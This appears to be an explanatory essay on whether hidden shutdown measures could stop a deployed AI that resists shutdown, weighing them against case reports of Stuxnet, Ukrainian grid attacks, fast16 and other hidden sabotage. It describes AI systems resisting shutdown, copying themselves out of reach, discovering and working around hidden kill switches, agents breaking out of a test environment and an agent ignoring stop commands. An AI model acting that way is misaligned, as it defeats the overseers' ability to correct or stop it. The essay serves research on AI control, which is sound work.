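# Could covert sabotage stop a deployed AI that resists shutdown?

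## What a covert fallback would have to achieve

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems stop them much as they stop other software, by closing an account, blocking access or switching off machines. Writers on AI safety have long asked what people could do if a system resisted those steps. Some answers rely on people having a way to disable the system that it would not discover until too late. This might be a hidden off-switch, a sudden loss of power or chips, or an input that makes the model fail.

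A *deployed AI* is a model in working use, usually running as many copies in data centres. It is *uncooperative* when it evades or works against attempts to correct, restrict or stop it, whatever the cause. A *fallback* is a measure people hold in reserve in case ordinary means of control fail. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), uses *loss of control* for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for handling such incidents, uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A covert fallback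 is useful only in the "extremely costly" cases, because nobody needs it when control is easy to regain and it will not work when regaining control is impossible.

### How a deployed model runs

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which are stored in files. The files do nothing until a computer loads them onto specialised chips and supplies an input. Operators make more copies to serve more users, and deleting one copy leaves the rest intact. *ExaServe* (2026) describes software for running language models on supercomputers. The operator points the software to a directory of weights, and it copies the files to storage on each machine.

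Large companies do this across so many machines that no single one matters. *DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google spreads requests for thousands of models, including its Gemini models, over hundreds of "cells" (groups of servers in different places) and millions of chips. A request arrives at the nearest cell, where a router chooses which cell should handle it. Another router inside the chosen cell then picks a server. The routers check the state of the cells as often as every few milliseconds, and when one cell returns many errors they shift traffic to the others. Google's engineers built this to keep services fast and running, but the system would also handle sabotage of one cell like any other fault, by moving the work to other cells.

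A model running on a chip only produces output. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people can halt AI systems, separates the model from the program around it. If asked to send an email, the model outputs only a request. The program sends the email because it holds the *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that open the mail account. An *agent* is a model set up in this way to take actions with tools over many steps. Since the program is conventional software, people can stop the agent's actions by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

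Those controls are usually divided among several parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it to use, and the infrastructure operator runs the machines. Perez argues that each can stop part of an agentic system but none can stop all of it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) similarly notes that people can intervene at different levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre, and that the party with technical control at a given level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. For that reason, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that heavy users of cloud computing set up a direct line to the cloud operator, who can then shut down the hardware at their request. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on every organisation to name who has the authority to stop a running agent,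 not just to recommend stopping it. It compares the arrangement to a rocket launch, where one "no-go" from any station holds the rocket.

Withdrawing a deployed model can work well. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

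How hard it is to stop an AI depends most on where its copies are. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, as saying that locally "You literally unplug a cable", but that stopping an AI on a global scale is "almost impossible". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that very strong systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, but doubt that anyone knows how to shut it down once it has spread widely over personal computers. If a developer publishes its model's weights, or they leak, it cannot decommission the systems that other people build from them.

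### Failing to stop, and resisting a stop

News reports use "rogue" for very different things, and secrecy matters for only some of them.

A malfunctioning system does harm because it works badly. It may misread an instruction, or take a series of steps that each look sensible but together cross a line. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It carried on after she told it several times to stop, and she had to cut it off by other means. Ignoring a typed instruction is different from interfering with an attempt to unplug the system. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report also treats unreliable behaviour and loss of control as separate risks.

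Other systems get around a restriction because it stops them from finishing a task. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke out of a test environment, apparently to learn how a scoring program worked. Such a system may treat an off-switch as another obstacle if it interferes with the task.

A system that resists being stopped might disable the switch, move a copy of itself out of reach, or corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to use the switch. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, while a capable enough agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism.

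Secrecy gives no advantage against a program that has merely malfunctioned. It might help against a system that evades limits, if that system looks ahead for obstacles. It becomes the main concern only when a system resists shutdown. Outside observers may not be able to tell at first which kind of system they are dealing with.

### Open stops and covert ones

An *open emergency stop* is a shutdown capability that its owners say exists, even if they keep some details confidential. Refineries and chemical plants have them, and American legislators have proposed requiring them for AI. *Covert sabotage* means deliberately impairing a system while hiding from it the measure, its cause or who was responsible. Engineers can hide these separately. They may conceal that an off-switch exists, let the system detect a power failure but disguise it as an accident, or let it know that it was attacked but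 hide who did it.

A covert fallback targets the AI. Barnett and colleagues also discuss a plan in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, but that threat is aimed at a rival government, which has to know about it.

Three kinds of measure come up repeatedly:

- A *hidden shutdown measure* is a concealed feature, installed beforehand, that can disable a system.
- *Resource denial* stops a system by removing the power, chips, network access or accounts it needs.
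- An *adversarial input* is an input chosen to make a model fail in a way that ordinary inputs do not.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. This would be an open emergency stop if it were announced in advance, and a hidden shutdown measure if it were not.

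Keeping a stop mechanism quiet has drawbacks even when nothing resists it. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. As a result, people who needed the buttons did not know about them either. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs.

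### The argument for secrecy

A system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, since it can achieve nothing further once someone switches it off. Perez reviews formal versions of this argument. Elliott Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet some modest-looking conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or in some cases to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions if it is repeatedly interrupted.

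An AI that foresees a visible stop could prepare for it by acquiring other accounts or machines before anyone tries to shut it down. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before people detect the risk. To prepare, the AI needs a reason to stay on, the ability to arrange it, and knowledge of the coming shutdown. People may be unable to remove the reason or the ability, so a covert fallback aims to deny it the knowledge.

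A system could, however, guard against being stopped without knowing about any particular measure. For example, a spare copy of its weights on distant machines would defeat a great many measures at once, including ones it had never heard of. Secrecy is therefore less effective against a system that takes general precautions than against one that prepares only for the measures it can see, though it may still conceal the date of the shutdown.

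The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed two earlier versions of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on limiting what a very capable AI can do. "Stunting" means handicapping the system, for instance with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. According to John Danaher's account of the chapter for IEET, a technology ethics institute, Bostrom thought that a system stunted too much would be just another dumb piece of software, while one stunted too little would overcome the handicap. "Tripwires" are checks that trigger a shutdown when the system crosses some boundary. They might detect an attempt to break out of confinement, a sudden gain in ability, or a suspicious change in how the system represents its own goals. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* describes this method as testing the system "without its knowledge", perhaps with bait that would tempt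 an AI with bad intentions to reveal itself.

Bostrom explained the reason for the secrecy earlier in the book. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) retells it, behaving nicely in a confined test benefits a malicious AI as much as a friendly one, so good behaviour under a known test proves little. Bostrom also doubted tripwires, because an advanced system might subvert them in unforeseen ways and developers might lose patience with alarms that kept halting their work. Other readers thought the worry was overdone. The science writer Brian Clegg, quoted in the reading-group guide, felt that Bostrom had neglected the ways of pulling the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station".

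The word "tripwire" has since acquired a second, public meaning. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky uses it for levels of capability at which developers would commit in advance to act. Bostrom thought tripwires were most useful during development, while the AI was still confined, but a covert fallback has to work on a system already deployed in many copies, with credentials and paying users. People would also have to keep the means of stopping the system secret, possibly for years, whereas Bostrom's testers hid a test from it.

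### Five premises

For a covert fallback to be worth relying on, five things have to be true when people use it:

1. Ordinary shutdown has failed.
2. People still control something the AI depends on.
3. The measure has stayed hidden from the AI.
4. The measure works on first use, against every copy that matters.
5. A failed attempt does not leave people worse off than before.

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent to book cargo, with copies running in three data centres. Its engineers have hidden a feature in the serving software that can disable the model, and one day the agent begins to block attempts to shut it down. If the company can still revoke the agent's credentials, it doesn't need the hidden feature. If the agent has moved to strangers' machines, and pays for them from accounts the company cannot close, the feature sits in software the agent no longer uses. The agent may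 also have found the feature months ago, while maintaining the software, and worked around it. Or the feature might disable the copies in two data centres but miss the third, which keeps running and is now alerted to the attempt. If the attempt fails and the agent responds by cancelling shipments of medicine, the company would have done better to leave it alone.

Unlike the others, the last premise concerns the loss from a failed attempt. Taken literally, it is stricter than it needs to be. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth making when *p* times the gain from success exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss from failure, and a small loss may be acceptable when the alternative is an AI that nobody can stop. But *p* itself depends on premises 2, 3 and 4 all being true. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, all three would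 hold about half the time. They are probably not independent, because the abilities that let a system defeat ordinary shutdown also make it more likely to have found other resources and noticed what people were hiding. The same abilities that make premise 1 true therefore make the next three less likely.

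## Case reports: sabotage of industrial plants

The best-documented covert sabotage has targeted factories and power grids. Centrifuges, substations and refineries run on *industrial control systems*, computers that read sensors and operate motors, valves and switches. Since the late 2000s, several states have hidden software in these systems to damage or stop the machinery. The saboteurs were skilled, most had many months or years to prepare, and their victims were rarely watching for them. These cases help test the premises that a measure can stay hidden from its target and that it works on first use.

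### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, and further enrichment makes it usable in bombs. The plant's IR-1 centrifuges were an old design that broke often. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that up to ten percent failed each year in normal operation, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Iran had designed the plant so that engineers could replace broken machines quickly.

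Stuxnet was a *worm*, a program that copies itself between computers, developed mainly by the United States and Israel. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) retells the usual account of its origin, in which President George W. Bush asked his staff for a third option besides supporting an Israeli air strike or continuing negotiations that might fail. Much of this account comes from journalists' interviews with officials, and Aanonsen warns that the sources are opaque and selective.

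Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) cites forensic evidence that the Stuxnet operation took five years to develop. Ralph Langner, a control-systems expert who helped decipher Stuxnet's code, reported in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013) that an earlier and subtler variant had infected Iranian systems as early as 2007.

While the worm damaged the centrifuges, it showed the control room old readings from normal operation. According to Aanonsen, the plant's managers became convinced that human error was to blame. The attackers also limited the damage on purpose. Van Dine (2017) explains in *After Stuxnet* that breaking too many machines at once would have led Iranian engineers to the real cause much sooner. She quotes Langner as saying that the attackers could have broken the victim's neck but chose "continuous periodical choking instead".

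IAEA inspectors counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11 to 12 percent. The plant could expect to lose almost that many to ordinary breakage in a bad year, but these losses came within a few months. Their resemblance to ordinary breakage helped hide the sabotage, but it also limited how much damage the attackers could do without being detected.

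In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company discovered the Stuxnet worm. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers made the worm spread widely in the hope that someone would carry it in on a removable drive. Contractors then carried it out on their laptops to other clients, and from there it spread around the world. If Langner's date for the first variant is right, the operation had stayed hidden for about three years before it was discovered.

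### The dispute over what Stuxnet achieved

Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the broken centrifuges, but noted that a batch of badly made parts might also explain them. They could not confirm that the plant used the type of equipment the worm targeted. They concluded that Stuxnet failed if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but that it may have succeeded for a while if the goal was to break a limited number and slow Iran down without being noticed.

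The plant's output is harder to reconcile with a serious setback. Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while it was replacing the centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues pointed out that output was still far below the machines' design capacity, and that Iran afterwards had to feed in more gas per kilogram of product.

In a February 2011 update quoted in the newspaper Iran Times, the institute found that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. In the same month, PBS (2011) reported that Natanz appeared to have recovered. The plant had 5,184 centrifuges enriching uranium, and Iran had produced 3,606 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enough for two bombs if enriched further. *What Cyber Attack?*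 (Jones, 2011) also found that the rate of production was steady.

Counting only the broken centrifuges may understate the harm. The institute estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 machines in total, and that installation, routine breakage and sabotage had used up about 11,000. Iran also lost time by shutting down many of its centrifuges for months to prevent further damage. The institute thought that Iran's leaders must have felt exposed once they saw how much the attackers knew about the plant.

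Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, disagreed with nearly all of this. She judged the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argued that the 2009 version of the worm was neither very effective nor well timed. Datamation quotes her as saying that it "was of net benefit to Iran". One reason was that it exposed weaknesses in the plant that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and another was that production rose the following year. The rise in production is weaker evidence than it looks, since output might have risen faster without the attack. Claims of a long delay are uncertain for the same reason, because nobody can observe what Natanz would have produced if left undisturbed. The point about exposed weaknesses doesn't depend on that comparison, and it matters for any fallback because an attack that leaves the target running also shows it what to repair.

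Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet undercut the popular idea that computer attacks favour the weak, because building such a weapon was so complex that only strong states could manage it, and even they gained only a little. Rebecca Slayton found in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend against. But she also estimated that both sides valued the stakes at roughly a hundred times what they spent, so the expense is unlikely to have affected their decisions. People facing an AI that they could not otherwise stop would probably also care far more about the chance of success than about the expense.

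Contrary to Lindsay, Langner concluded that cyberweapons work and will shape military strategy this century. Aanonsen takes no side and asks how Stuxnet gained its reputation. Aanonsen argues that scholars, officials and the security industry together created the belief that such operations are strategically useful, partly by repeating warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came. Some writers credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Others point out that Iran's programme grew steadily from 2013 and that Iran later carried out cyberattacks of its own.

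Much of the disagreement about whether Stuxnet succeeded comes from uncertainty about its goal, which the attackers never published. Sabotage used as a fallback against an AI would have the clear goal of stopping it, and by that standard Stuxnet did not succeed, because Natanz continued to enrich uranium. Aanonsen lists a second attack on the plant, attributed to Israel, that destroyed centrifuges in 2021.

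### Attacks that showed themselves at once

Sabotage that shuts an AI down suddenly has to stay hidden only until someone triggers it, whereas Stuxnet had to stay hidden while it was doing damage. In that respect, attacks on power grids are a closer comparison.

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Maschmeyer, like most analysts, attributes the attack to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence. The hackers had sent their first deceptive emails to the power companies nineteen months earlier. On the day, they disconnected about thirty substations by remote control and flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls to slow the response. Ninety minutes later they deleted the data on the affected computers. The companies' staff were still able to switch to manual control, and power was back within six hours.

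Maschmeyer also reports that every affected company had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout. None acted on it or reported it, so the hackers succeeded mainly by luck.

A year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv. This time its software could in theory have done lasting physical damage, but that part of the attack failed because the hackers had made a basic technical error. Maschmeyer estimates that the lost power was enough to supply about 600,000 Ukrainian households. The operator had learned from the previous year's attack, so it switched to manual control and restored full power in 75 minutes.

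Retellings of these events tend to overstate their effects. Even Aanonsen, who criticises exaggerated fears of cyberwar, writes that the two attacks left "large parts of the country" without power for several hours. The first blackout affected less than one percent of Ukraine's population, according to Maschmeyer's figures, and few Ukrainian newspapers covered it.

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia installed malicious software, later named Triton, on separate safety controllers that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. These controllers were among the best-protected computers in the plant. According to an indictment that the US Justice Department unsealed in 2022, the intruders meant the software to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the controllers twice carried out an automatic emergency shutdown.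 The shutdowns led investigators to the software before it had done any physical damage. Anyone who hides a shutdown feature in a working system runs a similar risk, since a single accidental activation would reveal it.

In the most recent case, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than thirty wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, published its findings a month later. The attack disrupted the equipment for monitoring and controlling these sites. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to generate electricity. At the heat and power plant, where intruders had been stealing information since long before the attack, security software blocked the program meant to wipe the computers, and customers kept their heating.

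### The subversive trilemma

To explain why such operations tend to disappoint, Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of *subversion*, which means secretly exploiting a system's weaknesses to turn it against its owner. Subversion takes fewer resources and is less risky than open force, but the attacker has to work inside a system that other people designed and control. If those people notice the attack, they can usually stop it.

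An attacker would like to have three things, and Maschmeyer argues that each comes at the expense of the other two:

- *Speed* is the time from the start of preparation to the effect. Attackers who hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes.
- *Intensity* combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches. Greater intensity requires deeper or wider access, and that gives the defenders more chances to notice.
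- *Control* is the attacker's hold over the target system and over the consequences. It takes time to acquire, and it is easier to keep when the effects are small.

He calls this the *subversive trilemma*. An attacker can do well on at most two of the three, except in what he calls "unicorn" cases, in which the hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. Stuxnet's damage was tightly calibrated, which made the operation slower.

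Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using forensic reports, leaked documents and interviews with 23 people. He chose this conflict because it should have favoured the attackers. Russia is a leading cyber power, its spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and the hackers had years to improve.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disabled the commission's computers days before a presidential election | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours, and the vote went ahead |
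| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff restored power by hand within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv; the attempt at lasting damage failed | Staff restored power by hand in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | The worm spread to 65 countries, including Russia, and brought sanctions on its makers |
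| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked the data of about 200 victims, most of them in Russia | The disruption was temporary and reversible |

NotPetya was the only one of the five operations with a measurable effect on Ukraine as a whole, reducing its economic output in 2017 by about half a percent. It was also the one its makers controlled least. They could not predict where it would spread, and it hit Russia's own state oil company. The same group spent twice as long building BadRabbit from largely the same code and limited its spread, and BadRabbit had almost no effect.

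The pattern fits the theory, but the test is less strict than it appears. It covers only five operations, and one group carried out four of them. Maschmeyer measures control partly by how quickly the victim recovers, so a short blackout lowers the control score almost by definition. He also dates the start of both power-grid attacks to May 2014, so the 31 months he counts for the second include the 19 months he counts for the first. The extra time may only reflect that the hackers struck again a year later. His comparison of NotPetya with BadRabbit is stronger, because the same people used similar code for similar ends and mainly changed how tightly they controlled it.

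Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs are real but thinks Maschmeyer overstates them, because one operation can hit many systems at once and the effects of repeated operations can add up. Healey also suspects that past operations look mild because states have not yet been willing to take greater risks. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) argues that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Stopping an uncooperative AI would be about as important and urgent as a goal can be. If Maschmeyer is right, a covert fallback would be least dependable in the situation it was meant for. Healey's objection is also somewhat persuasive here, since people in that situation would accept side effects that no government accepted in Ukraine.

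Both sides have to argue from the operations that somebody discovered. If a sabotage program worked perfectly, a plant's engineers might blame the breakdowns on the parts supplier, and no researcher would count the case as sabotage. Stuxnet would have remained undiscovered if it had not spread beyond Natanz, and researchers described another sabotage program, fast16, only many years after its creation. The published record therefore probably makes covert sabotage look easier to detect, and perhaps less successful, than it is. Failures are also missing from the record, because attackers who give up or never get in have no reason to report it. Nobody knows whether more successes or more failures are missing. But the hidden successes are likely to be mostly slow and subtle, since a sudden halt to a large system is hard to overlook. They would therefore provide little evidence of whether people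 can stop something completely at a moment of their choosing.

### From power plants to AI systems

In every case here where an attack disrupted operations, the plant or grid eventually returned to work. A delay can still be useful if people act during it. Suppose a hidden measure halted an AI for six hours, as long as the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. If its operators used that time to close its accounts, isolate its machines and remove its copies, an ordinary shutdown would become possible again. But the AI would resume work if they had no next step ready, and it would know that they had tried to stop it.

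How long a delay lasts depends on how the target recovers. Iran drew on its supply of spare centrifuges, which were slow and costly to make. An AI that has its weights and some free chips can start a new copy without manufacturing anything, so losing a tenth of its copies would hardly matter. Ukraine's power, however, came back because people who wanted it restored went to the switches. An AI in a data centre could not reconnect its machines itself, and staff who understood why the machines were off would be reluctant to do it. A physical interruption might therefore last longer than one in software, provided that the AI had no machines elsewhere and could not persuade or pay someone to help.

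An AI's operators differ most from the saboteurs in these cases in how much they already know about the target. The makers of Stuxnet needed intimate details of a secret plant. Van Dine quotes Langner's view that "even the slightest oversight or any configuration change" would have made the first version useless. Van Dine suggests that disguising the attack probably cost the most, and that intelligence was also expensive. A company that runs an AI already has the plans of its own data centres and doesn't need to break into them. The trilemma would constrain the company less, because part of it comes from having to learn somebody else's system.

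The company would still have to keep the fallback secret. Preparing it years ahead avoids haste in a crisis, but Maschmeyer points out that slow operations give the target more time to discover them. Operators also often change the software that runs AI models, so a measure that worked in spring may fail by autumn. Someone would have to keep testing it, and each test would give the AI another chance to notice. The Ukrainian companies noticed the intruders in their networks and did nothing, but people could not count on the same neglect from an AI that was looking for threats to itself.

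The company's advantage of ownership also doesn't extend to copies of the AI running on other people's machines. To sabotage those copies, the company would have to find the machines, learn how they work and get in unnoticed. Stuxnet's developers needed about five years to do this for a single plant, even though they knew its location.

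## Case reports: hidden changes and lockouts in computing systems

Stuxnet damaged machinery, so the engineers at Natanz knew that something was wrong even while they blamed the wrong cause. A hidden change to a computing system can be harder to notice because it may only make some results wrong, or do nothing until an event triggers it. Such changes are also closer than centrifuge sabotage to what a company might hide in the software or chips that run an AI. Several cases since 2005 give some idea of how long such changes stay hidden, who finds them and what happens after they are discovered.

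### fast16

In April 2026 Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, researchers at the security firm SentinelOne, presented a sabotage program that nobody had publicly explained before. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates its core components to 2005, five years before the discovery of Stuxnet. The program altered the results of high-precision calculations and spread by itself between computers. SentinelOne believes its makers wanted the same errors to appear across an entire facility. An engineer who rechecked a result on a colleague's machine would then have got the same wrong answer.

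A month later, researchers at the security firm Symantec worked out that the calculations were for simulating weapons explosions. Kim Zetter's news article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that fast16 interfered with at least two programs that engineers commonly used for this at the time, replacing the real output with false data.

These findings rest on the code, which anyone with a copy can study, but who wrote the program and whom it targeted have to be inferred. The name fast16 appears in a leaked collection of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, SentinelOne found other evidence that the program may be American. The leak alone would not prove this, since an intelligence agency has reason to track other countries'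 programs as well as its own. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says that it was used against Iran. Zetter calls Iran only the likely target. The Chinese security firm Antiy disputes SentinelOne's timeline and its motives for publishing, and the title of Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* indicates that it regards the publication as psychological warfare.

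The effects of fast16 are unknown. Schneier quotes a description of what the program could do, from causing faulty research to catastrophic damage to equipment, but no public evidence shows that it delayed a weapons programme or that any engineer acted on a false result. Its makers may not have known its effects either, because sabotage that works by producing errors the victim overlooks gives the saboteur few signs of success. A company that secretly impaired an AI in this way would also have trouble telling whether it had worked.

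The program stayed unexplained for about 21 years, but its makers hid it less well than that figure suggests. According to HackingPassion's blog post *fast16 Pre-Stuxnet Cyber Sabotage*, someone uploaded a copy in October 2016 to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products. Almost none of them flagged it, but the file was available there to specialists for more than nine years.

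The figure is also weak evidence of how long secrecy was useful. Fast16 runs only on computers with single-core processors, which newer designs were already starting to replace in 2005. This supports dating the program to that year, although a saboteur could have written it later for a plant with old machines. It also means that the program had probably lost most of its possible targets well before anyone exposed it. Replacing an AI's chips could make a hidden measure useless in the same way.

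### Trains that would not start

A lockout is harder to overlook than a wrong calculation, because people notice when a machine stops. For years, some Impuls passenger trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag broke down in suspicious ways, often after an independent workshop had serviced them. Security researchers from the group Dragon Sector traced the stoppages to locks in the trains' software, and Polish news outlets published the story in late 2023. According to Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), the researchers allege that the code was there to disable trains after repairs the manufacturer had not authorised.

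Newag denies responsibility and blames interference by others. It sued Dragon Sector and the workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), in the Warsaw District Court. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) describes the claims as defamation and gross copyright infringement. Newag put the harm to its reputation at 1.37 million euros, according to Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (2024).

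The case opened on 28 August 2024. Michał Woźniak reported in *Newag admits* that the company had conceded that the Dragon Sector researchers did not modify the software in the trains' on-board controllers. That makes it hard to argue that the researchers planted the locks, but it does not establish who did. In March 2025 Railway News still described the code as alleged, and there appears to be no public ruling on where it came from.

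The stoppages led to the discovery of the locks, whoever wrote them. A workshop that cannot get a customer's train running has a strong reason to pay for an investigation, and researchers with physical access to the train can take as long as they need. The locks stayed hidden while each breakdown looked like an isolated fault, but that explanation became less believable as breakdowns recurred after outside repairs. A measure that disables only one or two copies of an AI might pass for a fault once, but operators or the remaining copies could find the pattern if it happened again.

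### The Eaton kill switch

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for Eaton, an American power-management company, from 2007 to 2019. According to Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer's Systems* (2025), he became disgruntled in 2018, when a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access to the company's systems. Prosecutors said he began writing malicious code that year. Some of it crashed servers, and another part, the "kill switch", would lock other employees out if the company dismissed him.

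The kill switch went off on 9 September 2019, locking out thousands of users around the world. Security Boulevard writes that Eaton had fired the developer, but according to a Justice Department statement in Security Affairs' *Former developer jailed after deploying kill-switch malware at Ohio firm*, the company placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. Eaton's investigators put the cost at more than $360,000.

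Lu had not hidden his authorship well, since the kill switch's name abbreviated a phrase containing his own name. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) reports that police arrested him in April 2021 and that a court convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. In August 2025 he received four years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

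This is the most encouraging case here for a hidden shutdown measure. Lu knew the system from the inside, as an AI company would know its own. His code stayed in place for between several months and almost two years, nobody is known to have found it, and it worked the first time it was needed. But Eaton's staff had no particular reason to look for sabotage by a colleague. His code also locked people out of a system, whereas a shutdown measure would have to stop the system itself and keep it stopped. Eaton could repair the damage with its remaining staff and computers, and the reported cost is small for a multinational company.

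Lu's crime was doing this without permission. A company that hid a switch in its own AI would be in a different legal position, but if it used the switch, customers who relied on the AI would lose service just as suddenly.

### Suspicion of Nvidia's chips

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned executives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over concerns that its H20 chips might contain hidden features for tracking them or shutting them down remotely. No evidence of a remote shutdown feature became public. American politicians had helped make the concern credible in May, when a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to include technology for detecting smuggled chips. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that the bill left room for further measures, including remote kill switches.

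Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. It says that Nvidia's chips have none of these features and argues that chips should not have them. Reber pointed out that the company's processors also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. A secret means of disabling the chips would be a weakness in all of these. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published the statement in English and Chinese and called built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

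Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in denying that its chips had a hidden switch, but its argument about hackers is plausible. The denial is weak evidence, because a company with a hidden switch would deny it too. Outsiders would have to examine the chips to learn more, and even a careful examination might miss a switch.

Whether or not the suspicion was true, Nvidia had to answer to one government for features that another was considering requiring, and to reassure customers about something it could not easily disprove. It is unknown how many sales Nvidia lost as a result, if any, and Chinese buyers had other reasons to be wary of American chips. But a developer or government that wanted to hide a shutdown measure in widely sold hardware would face buyers who already suspect one. An AI that read the same news could also decide that relying on one supplier's chips was risky, even if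 it found no such measure.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

An old suspicion about American cryptography also persisted because it is hard to show that a hidden feature is absent. A model helped settle most of that question in October 2026.

Websites and programs use *digital signatures* to prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Many signatures depend on an *elliptic curve*, an equation whose points a computer can easily combine but cannot feasibly separate. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a list of curves for this purpose. Each came with a *seed*, an arbitrary-looking number that a fixed procedure scrambled to produce part of the equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation.

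Because of the scrambling, the agency could not choose a weak curve and work backward to its seed. It could, in principle, have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a flaw that only it knew about. The worry was reasonable, since the NSA did insert a *backdoor*, a hidden way past the protection, into a different cryptographic standard, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the agency was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than fifteen years.

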